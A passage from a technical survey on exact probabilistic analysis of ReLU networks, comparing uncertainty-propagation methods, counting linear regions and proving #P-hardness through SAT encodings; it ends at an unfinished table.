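They tested PLT on 13 public data sets with 2 to 35 features. The data contained no uncertainty, so they marked each value of the important features as uncertain with probability 25 or 50 percent. A standard method for filling in missing data then generated several possible replacements for each marked value. They estimated a smooth distribution of the uncertain features from these replacements and used it as the network's random input.

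They compared the resulting output distributions with Monte Carlo simulations, doubling the number of samples until the simulated distribution stopped changing noticeably. Their main measure is the L1 distance, the integral of the absolute difference between two densities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Half of this distance is the largest error in the probability of any set of outputs.

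The three competing methods make stronger simplifications. The active subspace method samples from a simpler function that approximates the network. The unscented transform runs a few chosen inputs through the network to estimate the output's mean and variance. The Gaussian method assumes that every neuron's value is Gaussian and independent of the others in its layer.

| Data set | Values marked uncertain | PLT | Active subspace | Unscented transform | Gaussian neurons |
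|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 50% | 0.012 | 0.235 | 0.415 | 0.522 |
| Iris | 25% | 0.023 | 0.564 | 0.999 | 1.854 |
| Breast cancer | 50% | 0.230 | 0.281 | 22.927 | 1.632 |
| California house prices | 50% | 0.304 | 0.415 | 0.750 | 0.836 |

PLT had the smallest distance on every data set, but its accuracy varied. Its distance of 0.023 on Iris means no probability is off by more than about 0.012. On California, the error could be as large as 0.152. Some of the difference may come from the simulation rather than PLT.

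The value of 22.927 can't be right, because an L1 distance between probability distributions is at most 2. Four of the unscented transform's results exceed this limit. Most likely, its density was a very narrow Gaussian whose values at a few grid points did not represent its total probability of 1. These four results are therefore weak evidence of how good the unscented transform is.

The poor results for Gaussian neurons have a clearer explanation. Suppose one Gaussian input feeds two neurons with weight 1 and no bias. The two pre-activations are always equal, so all their joint probability lies on a diagonal line. If we treat them as independent, we spread the probability over the whole plane and give the line probability zero. Krapf and colleagues prove that the independence assumption likewise gives zero probability to the set containing all the true pre-activations whenever a first layer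 has more neurons than inputs, every neuron has a nonzero weight and the Gaussian input is not confined to a flat set.

### Exact cdfs for polynomial densities

A piecewise linear or quadratic function would approximate the input density better than a piecewise constant one. Krapf and colleagues show that the error shrinks like ε^(k+1) for degree k. They still use constants, arguing that higher-degree densities can't be propagated exactly because this would require integrals over polytopes. Kofnov and colleagues disagree and give an exact method.

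Their theorem assumes that the input lies in a box cut into simplices K₁, K₂, …, with a polynomial density $p_i$ on each $K_i$. For each simplex $K_i$ and region $R_j$, we cut the part of their intersection where the output is at most y into simplices $T_{ij1}, T_{ij2}, \dots$. Then

$$F(y)=\sum_i\sum_j\sum_s\int_{T_{ijs}}p_i(x)\,dx,$$

and Lasserre's formula gives each integral exactly.

Kofnov and colleagues are right about this, and their approach would also work for the output density, because a slice of a polytope is a lower-dimensional polytope that we can cut into simplices in the same way. Even when the input density is constant, we need the volume of each slice, which is itself an integral over a polytope.

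PLT's constant approximation is also more accurate than claimed. The integral of a linear function over a simplex equals the simplex's volume times the average of the function's values at the vertices. PLT assigns exactly this probability in step 4, so its bins would not change if it used linear interpolation instead of constants. The remaining error in the bins comes from the curvature of the density and from assigning each small simplex to a single bin.

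Kofnov and colleagues demonstrate their theorem on the Iris data, which contain measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Their network has two inputs, sepal length and sepal width, and three hidden layers of 12 neurons each. (The main text calls it a "12-neuron" network, but the appendix shows 12 neurons per layer.) It has one output per species. After scaling, the two inputs follow Beta(2, 2) and Beta(3, 2) distributions, so if they are independent, their joint density is a single polynomial of degree five:

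$$p(x_1,x_2)=72\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2^2(1-x_2).$$

They computed the cdf of the output for the species *Setosa* at 100 thresholds, and it matches the cdf estimated from 100,000 random samples. That estimate has a standard error of up to 0.0016, so the comparison could not reveal smaller differences.

### Bounds for other networks and densities

A Gaussian density is not polynomial, and tanh, another common activation function, is not piecewise linear. Kofnov and colleagues enclose such functions between simpler ones. Suppose we have two ReLU networks with f₋ ≤ f ≤ f₊ everywhere in the input box, and two piecewise polynomial functions with 0 ≤ p₋ ≤ p ≤ p₊. If f(x) is at most y, then f₋(x) is too, so the lower network gives the upper bound on the cdf:

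$$\int_{\{f_+(x)\le y\}}p_-(x)\,dx\ \le\ F(y)\ \le\ \int_{\{f_-(x)\le y\}}p_+(x)\,dx.$$

To build the two networks, they enclose each activation function between piecewise linear functions. Consider a tanh neuron whose pre-activation τ lies between 0 and 1. The curve bends downwards there, so its tangents lie above it and its chords lie below it. The tangents at 0 and 1 cross at τ = 0.589 and form the upper bound

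$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tau)-0.580\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tau-0.589),$$

which exceeds tanh by at most 0.060. Two chords that meet at τ = 1/2 form a lower bound with an error of at most 0.023. If we halve the interval and draw tangents in both halves, the upper bound's error falls to 0.022. Where the curve bends upwards, tangents give the lower bound and chords the upper bound.

Overestimating a neuron that has a negative weight in the next layer makes that layer's sum too small. The upper network therefore uses the upper bound for each neuron with a positive weight and the lower bound for each neuron with a negative weight. This requires activation functions that are increasing, but combinations of them can represent many other operations. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the maximum of two numbers is ½(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|).

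Accurate bounds require a larger network because each tanh neuron becomes several ReLUs. Kofnov and colleagues used five or ten segments for each part of the curve that bends in one direction. With ten segments, the bounds were nearly indistinguishable from a tanh network of the same size as the Iris network above. But tanh has two such parts and each segment has two linear pieces, so one neuron can then require up to 40 ReLUs for each bound.

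A ReLU network needs no such enclosure, so any gap between the cdf bounds comes only from bounding the density. For example, suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 equal parts and bound the Beta(2, 2) density on each part by its smallest and largest values there. The areas under the two bounds differ by 0.03, and so do the cdf bounds once y exceeds every possible output. With two inputs, the same spacing requires 10,000 cells.

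Kofnov and colleagues prove that their bounds converge to F(y) wherever F is continuous, but the bounds may not converge where F jumps. In the square example, F(0) = 1/4. If f₊ is slightly above f everywhere, f₊ is always positive, so the lower bound at y = 0 is zero however close f₊ is to f.

In their experiments, only the noisy features are random and the others keep fixed values. The integrals therefore have at most three dimensions even for the Wine data, which have 13 features. The Iris and Wine tests reuse the trained networks and input distributions of Krapf and colleagues. The table shows the average distance between the upper and lower cdf bounds:

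| Data set | Values marked uncertain | 1 noisy feature | 2 noisy features | 3 noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 25% | 0.010 | 0.012 | no result |
| Iris | 50% | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.069 |
| Wine | 25% | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.00008 |
| Wine | 50% | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.066 |

For a diabetes network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons and Gaussian noise on one feature, the average distance was 0.013. The smallest value in the table comes from only two test cases. In most groups, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some cases have much wider bounds. Bounds a few percentage points apart can describe the general shape of the distribution but can't establish that a failure is rare. Kofnov and colleagues hope to make the method fast enough for larger networks.

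### Gaussian mixtures and the search for likely patterns

Chaudhari and Moura assume that the input follows a mixture of Gaussians, which can approximate any density. If component k has weight $\alpha_k$, then

$$P(X\in R_j)=\sum_k\alpha_k\,P(H_{jk}\in O_j),$$

where $H_{jk}$ is the Gaussian vector of all hidden pre-activations under pattern j and component k, and $O_j$ is the orthant with the signs that pattern j requires. If we add the output to this vector, we can also obtain the output's cdf and density.

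They state that the output follows a mixture of truncated Gaussians, meaning ordinary Gaussians restricted to a set. This is true if the network is one-to-one on each region, but it fails for most networks with fewer outputs than inputs. In the square example with Gaussian inputs, let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs measured in standard deviations from the mean. Both neurons are on when z₁ > |z₂|, and the output is then z₁/2. Since z₂ must lie between −z₁ and z₁, the density of z₁ within this region is proportional to φ(z₁)(2Φ(z₁) − 1), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. This density is zero at z₁ = 0, where a standard Gaussian restricted to positive values would have its peak. The orthant formula avoids this mistake because it keeps the conditions on all the hidden neurons.

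Their half-moon network has two inputs and 12 hidden neurons, so the covariance matrix of the pre-activations is singular. For such cases, Chaudhari and Moura suggest a change of variables, for example to the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, of which there are at most two here. Their shortcut of ignoring the correlations can run into the problem that Krapf and colleagues identify, because the true distribution lies on a flat set that has zero probability when the pre-activations are treated as independent.

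To model the whole half-moon data set, Chaudhari and Moura fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to each class. The method gave a false positive rate of 14.5 percent and a false negative rate of 8.8 percent, compared with 13.1 and 9.8 percent in simulations on the data themselves. Some of this difference may come from the fitted mixtures rather than the integrals.

For larger networks, they search for the most probable activation patterns instead of listing them all. In the first layer, they calculate each neuron's probability of being on. If this probability is close to 0 or 1, they fix the neuron as off or on, and otherwise they consider both states. For each resulting pattern, they compute the affine map to the next layer and repeat the procedure. (In their pseudocode, the mean is divided by the variance, but the correct calculation uses the standard deviation.)

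After the first layer, these probabilities are only approximate, because the algorithm applies each pattern's affine map to the entire input distribution instead of only the inputs with that pattern. The errors can be large. Suppose we add a second-layer neuron with pre-activation f − 1/2 to the square example. When both first-layer neurons are on, this neuron is on if z₁ > 1. The algorithm would calculate a 0.159 probability of it being on, but the correct value within the wedge is 0.534. If the algorithm fixed every neuron with a probability below 0.2 as off, it would lose more than half of the region's probability.

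Chaudhari and Moura tested the search on a handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 16 neurons, modelling each digit's images as a single Gaussian. When they fixed neurons with probabilities below 0.4 or above 0.6, the search found the patterns of only 1 to 16 percent of the test images, depending on the digit. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, it found 63 to 100 percent. We can add the missing probability to an upper bound, as with the sets that StarV drops.

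### Density or cdf?

Kofnov and colleagues also object that Krapf and colleagues compare histograms rather than the densities themselves. They argue that it's hard to tell whether the bins are narrow enough without knowing the output distribution. Point masses make this problem worse. In the square example, a histogram with bins of width 0.01 has a bar of height about 26 at zero, and halving the width nearly doubles the height. The cdf jumps by 1/4 at zero and can be evaluated at any threshold without bins.

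We can also use a cdf to compute the probability that a classifier picks class A, meaning that no other class scores higher. We subtract A's score from each of the others in a final linear layer and evaluate the joint cdf of the differences at zero.

The density shows more clearly than the cdf which outputs are typical and whether there are several peaks. We can estimate it from the differences between neighbouring cdf values. In the Iris example, Kofnov and colleagues found that such an estimate matched a histogram of simulated outputs better than a standard smoothing method did. However, bounds on the cdf don't give bounds on the density, because a tall, narrow peak in the density can change the cdf only slightly. A proven bound on the density's L1 error would bound the error of every probability computed from it, but Krapf and colleagues measure their actual error only by comparison with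 simulations.

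## How fast does the number of regions grow, and what keeps it small?

For one hidden layer, a formula from geometry gives the number of regions exactly. With more layers, the largest possible number grows exponentially with depth, but random and trained networks usually have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons. With ten or more inputs, even that is often too many regions to sum over, and exact computation then requires restricting the inputs or outputs considered. The counts below cover only regions with positive volume, which Stargalla and colleagues call proper activation regions.

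### One hidden layer

Each neuron in a single hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, so n neurons divide the d-dimensional input space into regions bounded by n hyperplanes. Let r(n, d) be the number of regions when the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that none are parallel and no more than d of them meet at a point.

Suppose n − 1 hyperplanes are already in place and we add one more. The old hyperplanes cut the new one, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, into r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each of these pieces splits one old region in two. Therefore

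$$r(n,d)=r(n-1,d)+r(n-1,d-1),\qquad r(0,d)=r(n,0)=1.$$

Binomial coefficients follow the same rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), and adding it up over i gives the formula we used earlier:

$$r(n,d)=\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

In the plane, for example, the first two lines cut the third into three pieces, so the third line adds three regions to the existing four. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) credits the general result to Thomas Zaslavsky and notes that hyperplanes reach this number only in general position.

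The table shows the result for 50 neurons. The times are based on a speed of about 290 regions per second, which StarV reached on one of the collision-avoidance networks.

| Inputs | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 4 seconds |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 2.3 hours |
| 10 | 1.34 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 years |

When n is much larger than d, the last term dominates and the sum is close to n^d/d!. Doubling the number of neurons then multiplies the number of regions by about 2^d, or 32 for five inputs. Adding an input multiplies the count by a larger factor at first. With 50 neurons, the second input multiplies it by 25 and the tenth by about 4. From the 50th input on, the count stays at 2⁵⁰, because every activation pattern already occurs.

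### Several layers

Within each region formed by the earlier layers, the next layer's pre-activations are affine, so its n neurons cut that region into at most r(n, d) pieces. L layers of width n therefore produce at most r(n, d)^L regions, which is of order n^(dL). The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists this bound and several refinements.

A network with one input shows how depth can multiply regions. Take blocks of two neurons that compute

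$$t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

On the interval from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second block therefore receives every value between 0 and 1 twice, once as t rises and once as it falls, so its output has two peaks and four linear pieces. Each further block doubles the number of pieces. Twenty blocks, with 40 neurons in total, give a sawtooth with 1,048,576 pieces, while a single layer of 40 neurons gives at most 41.

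Montúfar and colleagues extend this idea to d inputs. They divide each layer's neurons into d groups, and each group folds one input coordinate back and forth over itself. With n/d neurons per group, a layer folds (n/d)^d small cubes onto a single cube, and whatever the later layers do on that cube is repeated in all the small ones. The last layer cuts the cube with hyperplanes in general position. For L layers of width n ≥ d, some choice of weights therefore gives at least

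$$\Bigl\lfloor \frac nd\Bigr\rfloor^{d(L-1)}\ \sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom nj$$

regions. (The main text prints the second neuron of a group as max{0, 2x − 1}, which would turn the graph at 1/2. The appendix has the correct version, 2(x − 1).)

The upper bound r(n, d)^L can be too high because a layer with only k neurons on passes on at most k independent numbers. The next layer's hyperplanes then cut a space of at most k dimensions. The survey calls this the bottleneck effect and gives an upper bound that takes it into account:

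$$\sum_{(j_1,\dots,j_L)}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\binom{n_\ell}{j_\ell},\qquad j_\ell\le\min(d,\,n_\ell),\quad j_\ell\le n_m-j_m\ \text{for every earlier layer } m.$$

Here is what the bounds give for 50 neurons arranged in one layer or in five layers of ten:

| Inputs | One layer of 50 | Five layers of 10, at least | Five layers of 10, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 21,875,000 | 550,731,776 |
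| 5 | 2,369,936 | 668,991,488 | 1.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 1.34 × 10¹⁰ | 1,024 | 1.30 × 10¹⁴ |

The last two columns give lower and upper bounds on the maximum number of regions the deep network can have over all choices of weights. With two inputs, the deep network can have over 17,000 times as many regions as the shallow one. With ten inputs, each group has only one neuron and can't fold anything, so the construction doesn't help and the two bounds are very far apart.

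"Exponential" thus refers to different things, depending on what we vary:

| What grows | What stays fixed | Largest number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| width n | inputs, layers | polynomial in n, at most of order n^(dL) |
| layers | inputs, width (at least 2d) | exponential in the number of layers |
| inputs d | one layer of n neurons | roughly n^d/d! at first, then constant at 2ⁿ |
| neurons and inputs together (d ≥ n) | one layer | 2ⁿ |

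### Random and trained networks

The sawtooth depends on precise weights. If we multiply each block's output by 0.9, its peak is at 0.9 instead of 1, and some pieces no longer cross the next block's threshold at 1/2. After ten blocks there are 628 pieces instead of 1,024. If we multiply by 0.5, the peak just reaches the threshold and the count stays at two, however many blocks we add. Peaks above 1 also destroy pieces, because the next block maps values above 1 to negative numbers, which the ReLUs after it turn into a constant.

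In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) tested a similar sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth and 3n + 4 neurons. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases removed most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues point out that every network keeps its regions under small enough changes, so large counts aren't confined to isolated choices of weights. Both are right, but the changes must be very small here because each piece is less than a millionth wide after 20 blocks.

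In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on the average number of regions when the weights and biases are random. For a network with N hidden neurons and a cube above a certain minimum size,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\text{regions in the cube}]}{\text{volume of the cube}}\ \le\ \frac{(TN)^d}{d!}\qquad\text{if } N\ge d,$$

where T does not depend on the size of the cube. If N is smaller than d, the bound is 2^N. The theorem assumes that:

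- no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks;
- the weights have a joint density, and so do the biases once the weights are given;
- the gradient of every pre-activation z satisfies E‖∇z(x)‖^m ≤ C^m for some constant C, every m and every input x;
- the density of any k biases, given all other weights and biases, is at most C′^k for some constant C′.

Depth affects the bound only through these constants. The reason is easy to see with one input, where a new region begins wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. To cross zero many times, a pre-activation must oscillate, and the bias must place zero within the range of the oscillation. This requires steep slopes or many weights that fit together precisely, as in the sawtooth. Random weights rarely produce such oscillations, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of regions per unit of length.

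The theorem also applies to the random weights that training produces, but nothing guarantees that the constants stay small during training. In the revised version of their paper on linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick say that their theory suggests how the number of regions behaves during training but doesn't directly imply it. The evidence comes from experiments in which they trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in planes through the 784-dimensional input space. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially.

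They also tried to increase the number of regions with tasks that reward complicated functions. A network with three layers of 32 neurons learned digits with partly random labels. Such a network could have 32³ = 32,768 pieces along a line by the folding construction, but the measured number stayed near 96, the number of neurons. In another task, the same architecture memorised random labels for points in the plane. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and this number increased only by a small factor for every learning rate and initial weight scale they tried.

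Gaines and Bi provide exact counts for trained networks with more inputs. Their networks classify points from three Gaussian clusters, and each count is an average over several training runs. The last column gives the value of the one-layer formula for the same total number of neurons.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions counted | One layer with as many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 16 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
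| 4 | 4 × 16 | 624,000 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 2 × 16 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 5 | 3 × 16 | 1,780,000 | 1,925,357 |
| 5 | 4 × 16 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 |
| 5 | 4 × 4 | 1,207 | 6,885 |

The formula is a good estimate for the wider networks. For a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the construction of Montúfar and colleagues gives at least 9.9 × 10¹⁰ regions, about 20,000 times the trained average. In the last row, each layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs, so the bottleneck effect keeps the count well below the formula's estimate.

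The same formula may explain why Gaines and Bi had to stop their searches on networks with 128 neurons. For their house-price network, which has eight inputs, it gives 1.5 × 10¹² regions, which would take 167 years at 290 regions per second. For their image classifier, which has ten inputs, it gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ regions.

In experiments reported in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026), far fewer patterns occurred after training than the linear count along a line would suggest. The networks there have one hidden layer and no biases, so all their hyperplanes pass through the origin, which already reduces the number of regions. The randomised counting method in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) can provide an estimate for a particular network before a long enumeration begins. It gives a lower bound that holds with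 a chosen probability, and it is orders of magnitude faster than exact counting when there are many regions.

The number of faces per region also differs between the worst case and typical networks. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) constructs networks whose regions have, on average, nearly as many faces as the first layer has neurons, but in its experiments both random and trained networks had regions with few faces. The construction needs weights that tend to infinity. For almost all finite weights, the theorem of Gaines and Bi limits the average to 2d faces.

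Even so, the number of inputs stays in the exponent. For an image classifier with 784 inputs and 96 neurons, the bound for random networks is 2⁹⁶, the same as the number of possible activation patterns.

### Small input boxes

Only unstable neurons split regions, and a small input box may leave few of them. For one layer with five inputs, the largest number of regions falls quickly with the number of unstable neurons:

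| Unstable neurons | Largest number of regions |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2,369,936 |
| 25 | 68,406 |
| 8 | 219 |

The earlier network f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has two regions instead of four if x₁ is restricted to values between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ to values between 0.1 and 0.3. The first pre-activation then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first neuron is always on. The second pre-activation lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so only the second neuron is unstable.

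In general, let the box have centre c and extend a distance r in every coordinate. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b is unstable exactly when

$$|w\cdot c+b|<r\,(|w_1|+\dots+|w_d|).$$

Small boxes are much less useful when there are many inputs and all of them vary, because the sum on the right grows with the number of inputs d. Suppose the weights are random with variance 2/d, a standard choice before training, the biases are zero, and the coordinates of c have typical size 1. The left side is then typically about 1.4 for any d. With r = 0.05 and five inputs, the right side is about 0.13, and about 7 percent of the first-layer neurons are unstable. With 784 inputs, the right side is about 1.6, and about 74 percent are unstable.

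Even a small change to the input usually crosses a boundary between regions. In Hanin and Rolnick's digit networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008.

Unstable neurons are harder to find in later layers. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest and largest possible values of each neuron as if all the neurons could reach their extremes at once. On the unit square, it gives the bound of 2 for f that we saw earlier, instead of 1, so a next-layer neuron with pre-activation f − 3/2 looks unstable but is always off. Such loose bounds add computation time but don't change the region sum. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter method that minimises and maximises each pre-activation over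 a relaxed model of the earlier layers.

With a Gaussian input, as with the ProbStars, the box always leaves out some of the probability, and a smaller box leaves out more. For five independent inputs, a box extending three standard deviations on either side of the mean leaves out 1.3 percent, and one extending two leaves out 21 percent.

### Few random inputs

If only k of the d inputs are random and the rest are fixed at known values, the input stays on a k-dimensional slice. Each neuron's boundary meets this slice in a set of dimension k − 1, so k replaces d in the one-layer formula. With 50 neurons and two random inputs out of ten, the maximum number of regions falls from 13.4 billion to 1,276. The integrals also become two-dimensional.

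This makes the exact calculation feasible for some networks with hundreds of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick found tens of thousands of regions in a plane through the input space of a digit classifier with three layers of 64 neurons. As in the ProbStar example with 784 pixels, the random directions don't have to be individual inputs, so their number, k, can be 2 even if every pixel changes.

The saving disappears if each pixel has its own independent noise. Ignoring the weaker directions gives the probability for a different input distribution, and the difference may matter most for rare failures. If we fix inputs that are actually random, the probability we get holds only for those values. To get the overall probability, we have to average over many slices, usually by sampling them, which introduces sampling error. The worst case is also still possible on a slice, because the sawtooth has only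 one input.

### Sets that cannot reach the target

We can also stop splitting early. After each split, we bound the outputs that the current polytope can produce. If none of them lies in the target set, we discard the polytope. If all of them do, we add its entire probability to the total.

For example, suppose we want P(f > 3/2) on the unit square. At the start, interval arithmetic only shows that f is at most 2, so we split on the first neuron:

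1. Where the first neuron is off, f is at most 1 and we discard that half without splitting it again.
2. Where the first neuron is on, f could still be 2 according to the interval bounds, so we split on the second neuron.
3. Where the second neuron is off, f is again at most 1.
4. Where both are on, f = 2x₁ − 1, which a linear program shows to be at most 1.

The probability is zero, and we needed two splits instead of three. The saving is larger in bigger networks. If 15 unstable neurons are still unprocessed when we discard a polytope, we avoid up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 regions. In a network with few inputs, the polytope would usually have split into far fewer.

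Early discarding works best when most inputs are far from the boundary of the target set. When that boundary passes through many regions, we still have to find each of them. In the StarV query with 376,352 output sets, more than a fifth of the sets contained unsafe outputs, so discarding every safe set would have reduced the number by less than a factor of five. Early discarding helps even less when we compute a whole cdf, because every region contributes at some threshold.

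### Training for stable neurons

Training choices can also affect how many neurons are unstable. Plate and colleagues describe earlier work in which ℓ₁ regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights during training, made more neurons stable. This fits the instability condition above, where the same sum determines how far a pre-activation can move within the box. Other researchers have penalised instability directly. If training makes 20 of 50 neurons in one layer stable, the maximum number of regions for five inputs falls from 2.37 million to 174,437, a factor of almost 14.

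According to the survey, two common training methods instead lead to more regions. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values. Dropout also made optimisation problems that include the trained network harder to solve in some settings. The evidence on these training choices is limited. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that the earlier study by Plate's group used synthetic benchmark functions, and it lists three two-dimensional ones.

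Plate and colleagues reduce the number of regions by changing the network after training. They take neurons that are almost always off, shift their biases so that they are always off, and remove them. They then merge neurons with similar on–off behaviour, and make neurons that are almost always on permanently active. On an optimisation problem that combines three networks modelling chemical processes, these changes cut the solving time by 40 to 50 percent, and the solutions were within 1 percent of the reference. The time for a region sum also depends on the number of unstable neurons, but it differs from solving time because the sum has to cover every region.

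A region sum for the modified network gives the exact probability for that network, not for the original. We can bound the difference if the only change is to force some neurons into fixed states. The two networks give the same output whenever all of those neurons would have been in their forced states in the original network. If ten neurons each differ from their forced state with probability 0.001, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.01. That bound may be tight enough for estimating an acceptance rate, but it is useless for a one-in-a-million failure. The rare inputs that turn on a normally inactive neuron may also be the ones that cause the failure.

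## Is the cost unavoidable?

Exact computation is almost certainly slow in the worst case. A program that computed output probabilities exactly for every ReLU network could also count the solutions of any logical formula, and nobody expects a fast algorithm for that. The number of regions does not explain the difficulty, since output probabilities can be trivial to compute for a network with a million regions and hard to compute for a network with only one.

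### Deciding, counting and computing

It helps to separate three problems:

- deciding whether any input gives an output in the target set S;
- counting the regions;
- computing P(f(X) ∈ S).

The region sum solves the third problem by listing the regions, but another algorithm may not need to. For example, the sawtooth network with 20 blocks has 1,048,576 linear pieces, but we can find its output distribution without listing them when x is uniform between 0 and 1. The first block's output t(x) is at most y when x ≤ y/2 or x ≥ 1 − y/2, which has probability y. So t(x) is also uniform, and so is the output of every later block, which gives P(f ≤ y) = y.

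Conversely, the exact probability can be #P-hard to compute even with a single region, as we saw with polytope volumes. We therefore can't infer a lower bound on the work from a large region count, or an easy calculation from a small one.

### Writing a formula as a network

The standard way to prove such problems hard is to build a network that evaluates a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula is NP-complete, and counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

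If true is 1 and false is 0, then "not x" is 1 − x. A clause with the entries a, b and c becomes one neuron, ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which outputs 1 if no entry is true and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all the clause neurons from 1 gives an output g, which is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and at most 0 otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues used gadgets like these in 2017, and Stargalla and colleagues build on them.

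Take the formula "not x₁, and (x₁ or x₂)", for which g = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

| x₁ | x₂ | First clause neuron | Second clause neuron | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we set each input by a fair coin flip, P(g > 0) is 1/4. Multiplying this by 4, the number of assignments, gives 1, the number of solutions.

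Our inputs are usually continuous, so we need a first layer that turns them into bits. Suppose there are n independent standard normal inputs. For each one, we compute

$$b_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(Kx_i+\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(Kx_i-\tfrac12),$$

which is 0 for clearly negative $x_i$, 1 for clearly positive $x_i$, and rises from 0 to 1 on an interval of width 1/K around zero. An input lands in that interval with probability below 0.4/K. If the formula has k satisfying assignments, P(g > 0) therefore differs from k/2ⁿ by less than 0.4n/K. We choose K = n·2ⁿ. Then 2ⁿ·P(g > 0) is within 0.4 of k, and rounding it gives k exactly.

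The network has two hidden layers, with two neurons per variable and one per clause. For 30 variables, K has only 35 binary digits, so the network is quick to write down. Computing P(f(X) ∈ S) exactly is therefore #P-hard for Gaussian inputs as well, although it takes only one evaluation of Φ when the network has no hidden layers.

This network isn't suitable for the yes-or-no question, because an input near zero produces a fractional bit. Consider the formula that contains all four possible clauses on x₁ and x₂. No assignment satisfies it, but if both bits are 1/2, every clause neuron outputs 0 and g is 1. Stargalla and colleagues drop the ramps and subtract a penalty instead, the total distance of the inputs from their nearest values of 0 or 1:

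$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\varepsilon-\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(x_i,\{0,1\})-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)\Bigr),\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac1{n+1}.$$

This function is positive only near satisfying assignments, so some input gives a positive output exactly when the formula has a solution. The networks' weights are all 0, ±1 or ±2, so the hardness doesn't depend on steep ramps.

A variant of this network gives the count without rounding. Stargalla and colleagues take the minimum of f and ReLU(δ − total distance), with δ small enough that the clause neurons have no effect near a satisfying assignment. If the input is uniform on the unit cube, each satisfying assignment then contributes a corner simplex of volume δⁿ/n!, so the probability of a positive output is exactly k·δⁿ/n!.

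### Counting unsafe inputs on a grid

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study how to count the inputs to a network that violate a given safety property. On a continuous box this number is usually zero or infinite, so they restrict the inputs to a finite grid, arguing that a machine can represent only a limited number of decimal digits. Dividing the count by the number of grid points gives the violation rate, which is our P(f(X) ∈ S) for an input drawn uniformly from the grid.

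They prove that the problem is #P-complete, using inputs that are 0 or 1 and the clause encoding above. They suggest that the argument also works for finer grids, but it needs a correction there. If the grid includes 1/2, the formula with all four clauses has a false solution at (1/2, 1/2). Adding a penalty term like the one Stargalla and colleagues use removes it.

Their exact counter works with any yes-or-no verifier. It uses the verifier to check whether a box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains both, the counter halves it and repeats the checks on each half. In a small example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, it counts 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7 percent.

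For property 2, this counter ran out of time after 24 hours on many of the ACAS Xu networks, including 2-9 and 4-7. StarV's exact method needed 76 and 57 minutes for those two with Gaussian inputs. The machines and distributions differ, but StarV also has a geometric advantage. The boundary of the unsafe set is slanted, so a method that only halves boxes has to keep splitting down to single grid points all along it, whereas a star set can follow the boundary with one inequality. The randomised method that Marzari and colleagues propose took about four hours per network and gave intervals with an average width of 2.8 percentage points, at 99 percent confidence.

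Listing the safe or unsafe inputs is at least as hard as counting them. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use this to show that listing all safe inputs is #P-hard.

### Counting regions

The difficulty of counting regions depends partly on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature. The last column gives the counts for their small network, introduced at the start, which has two inputs and six hidden neurons.

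| Definition | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
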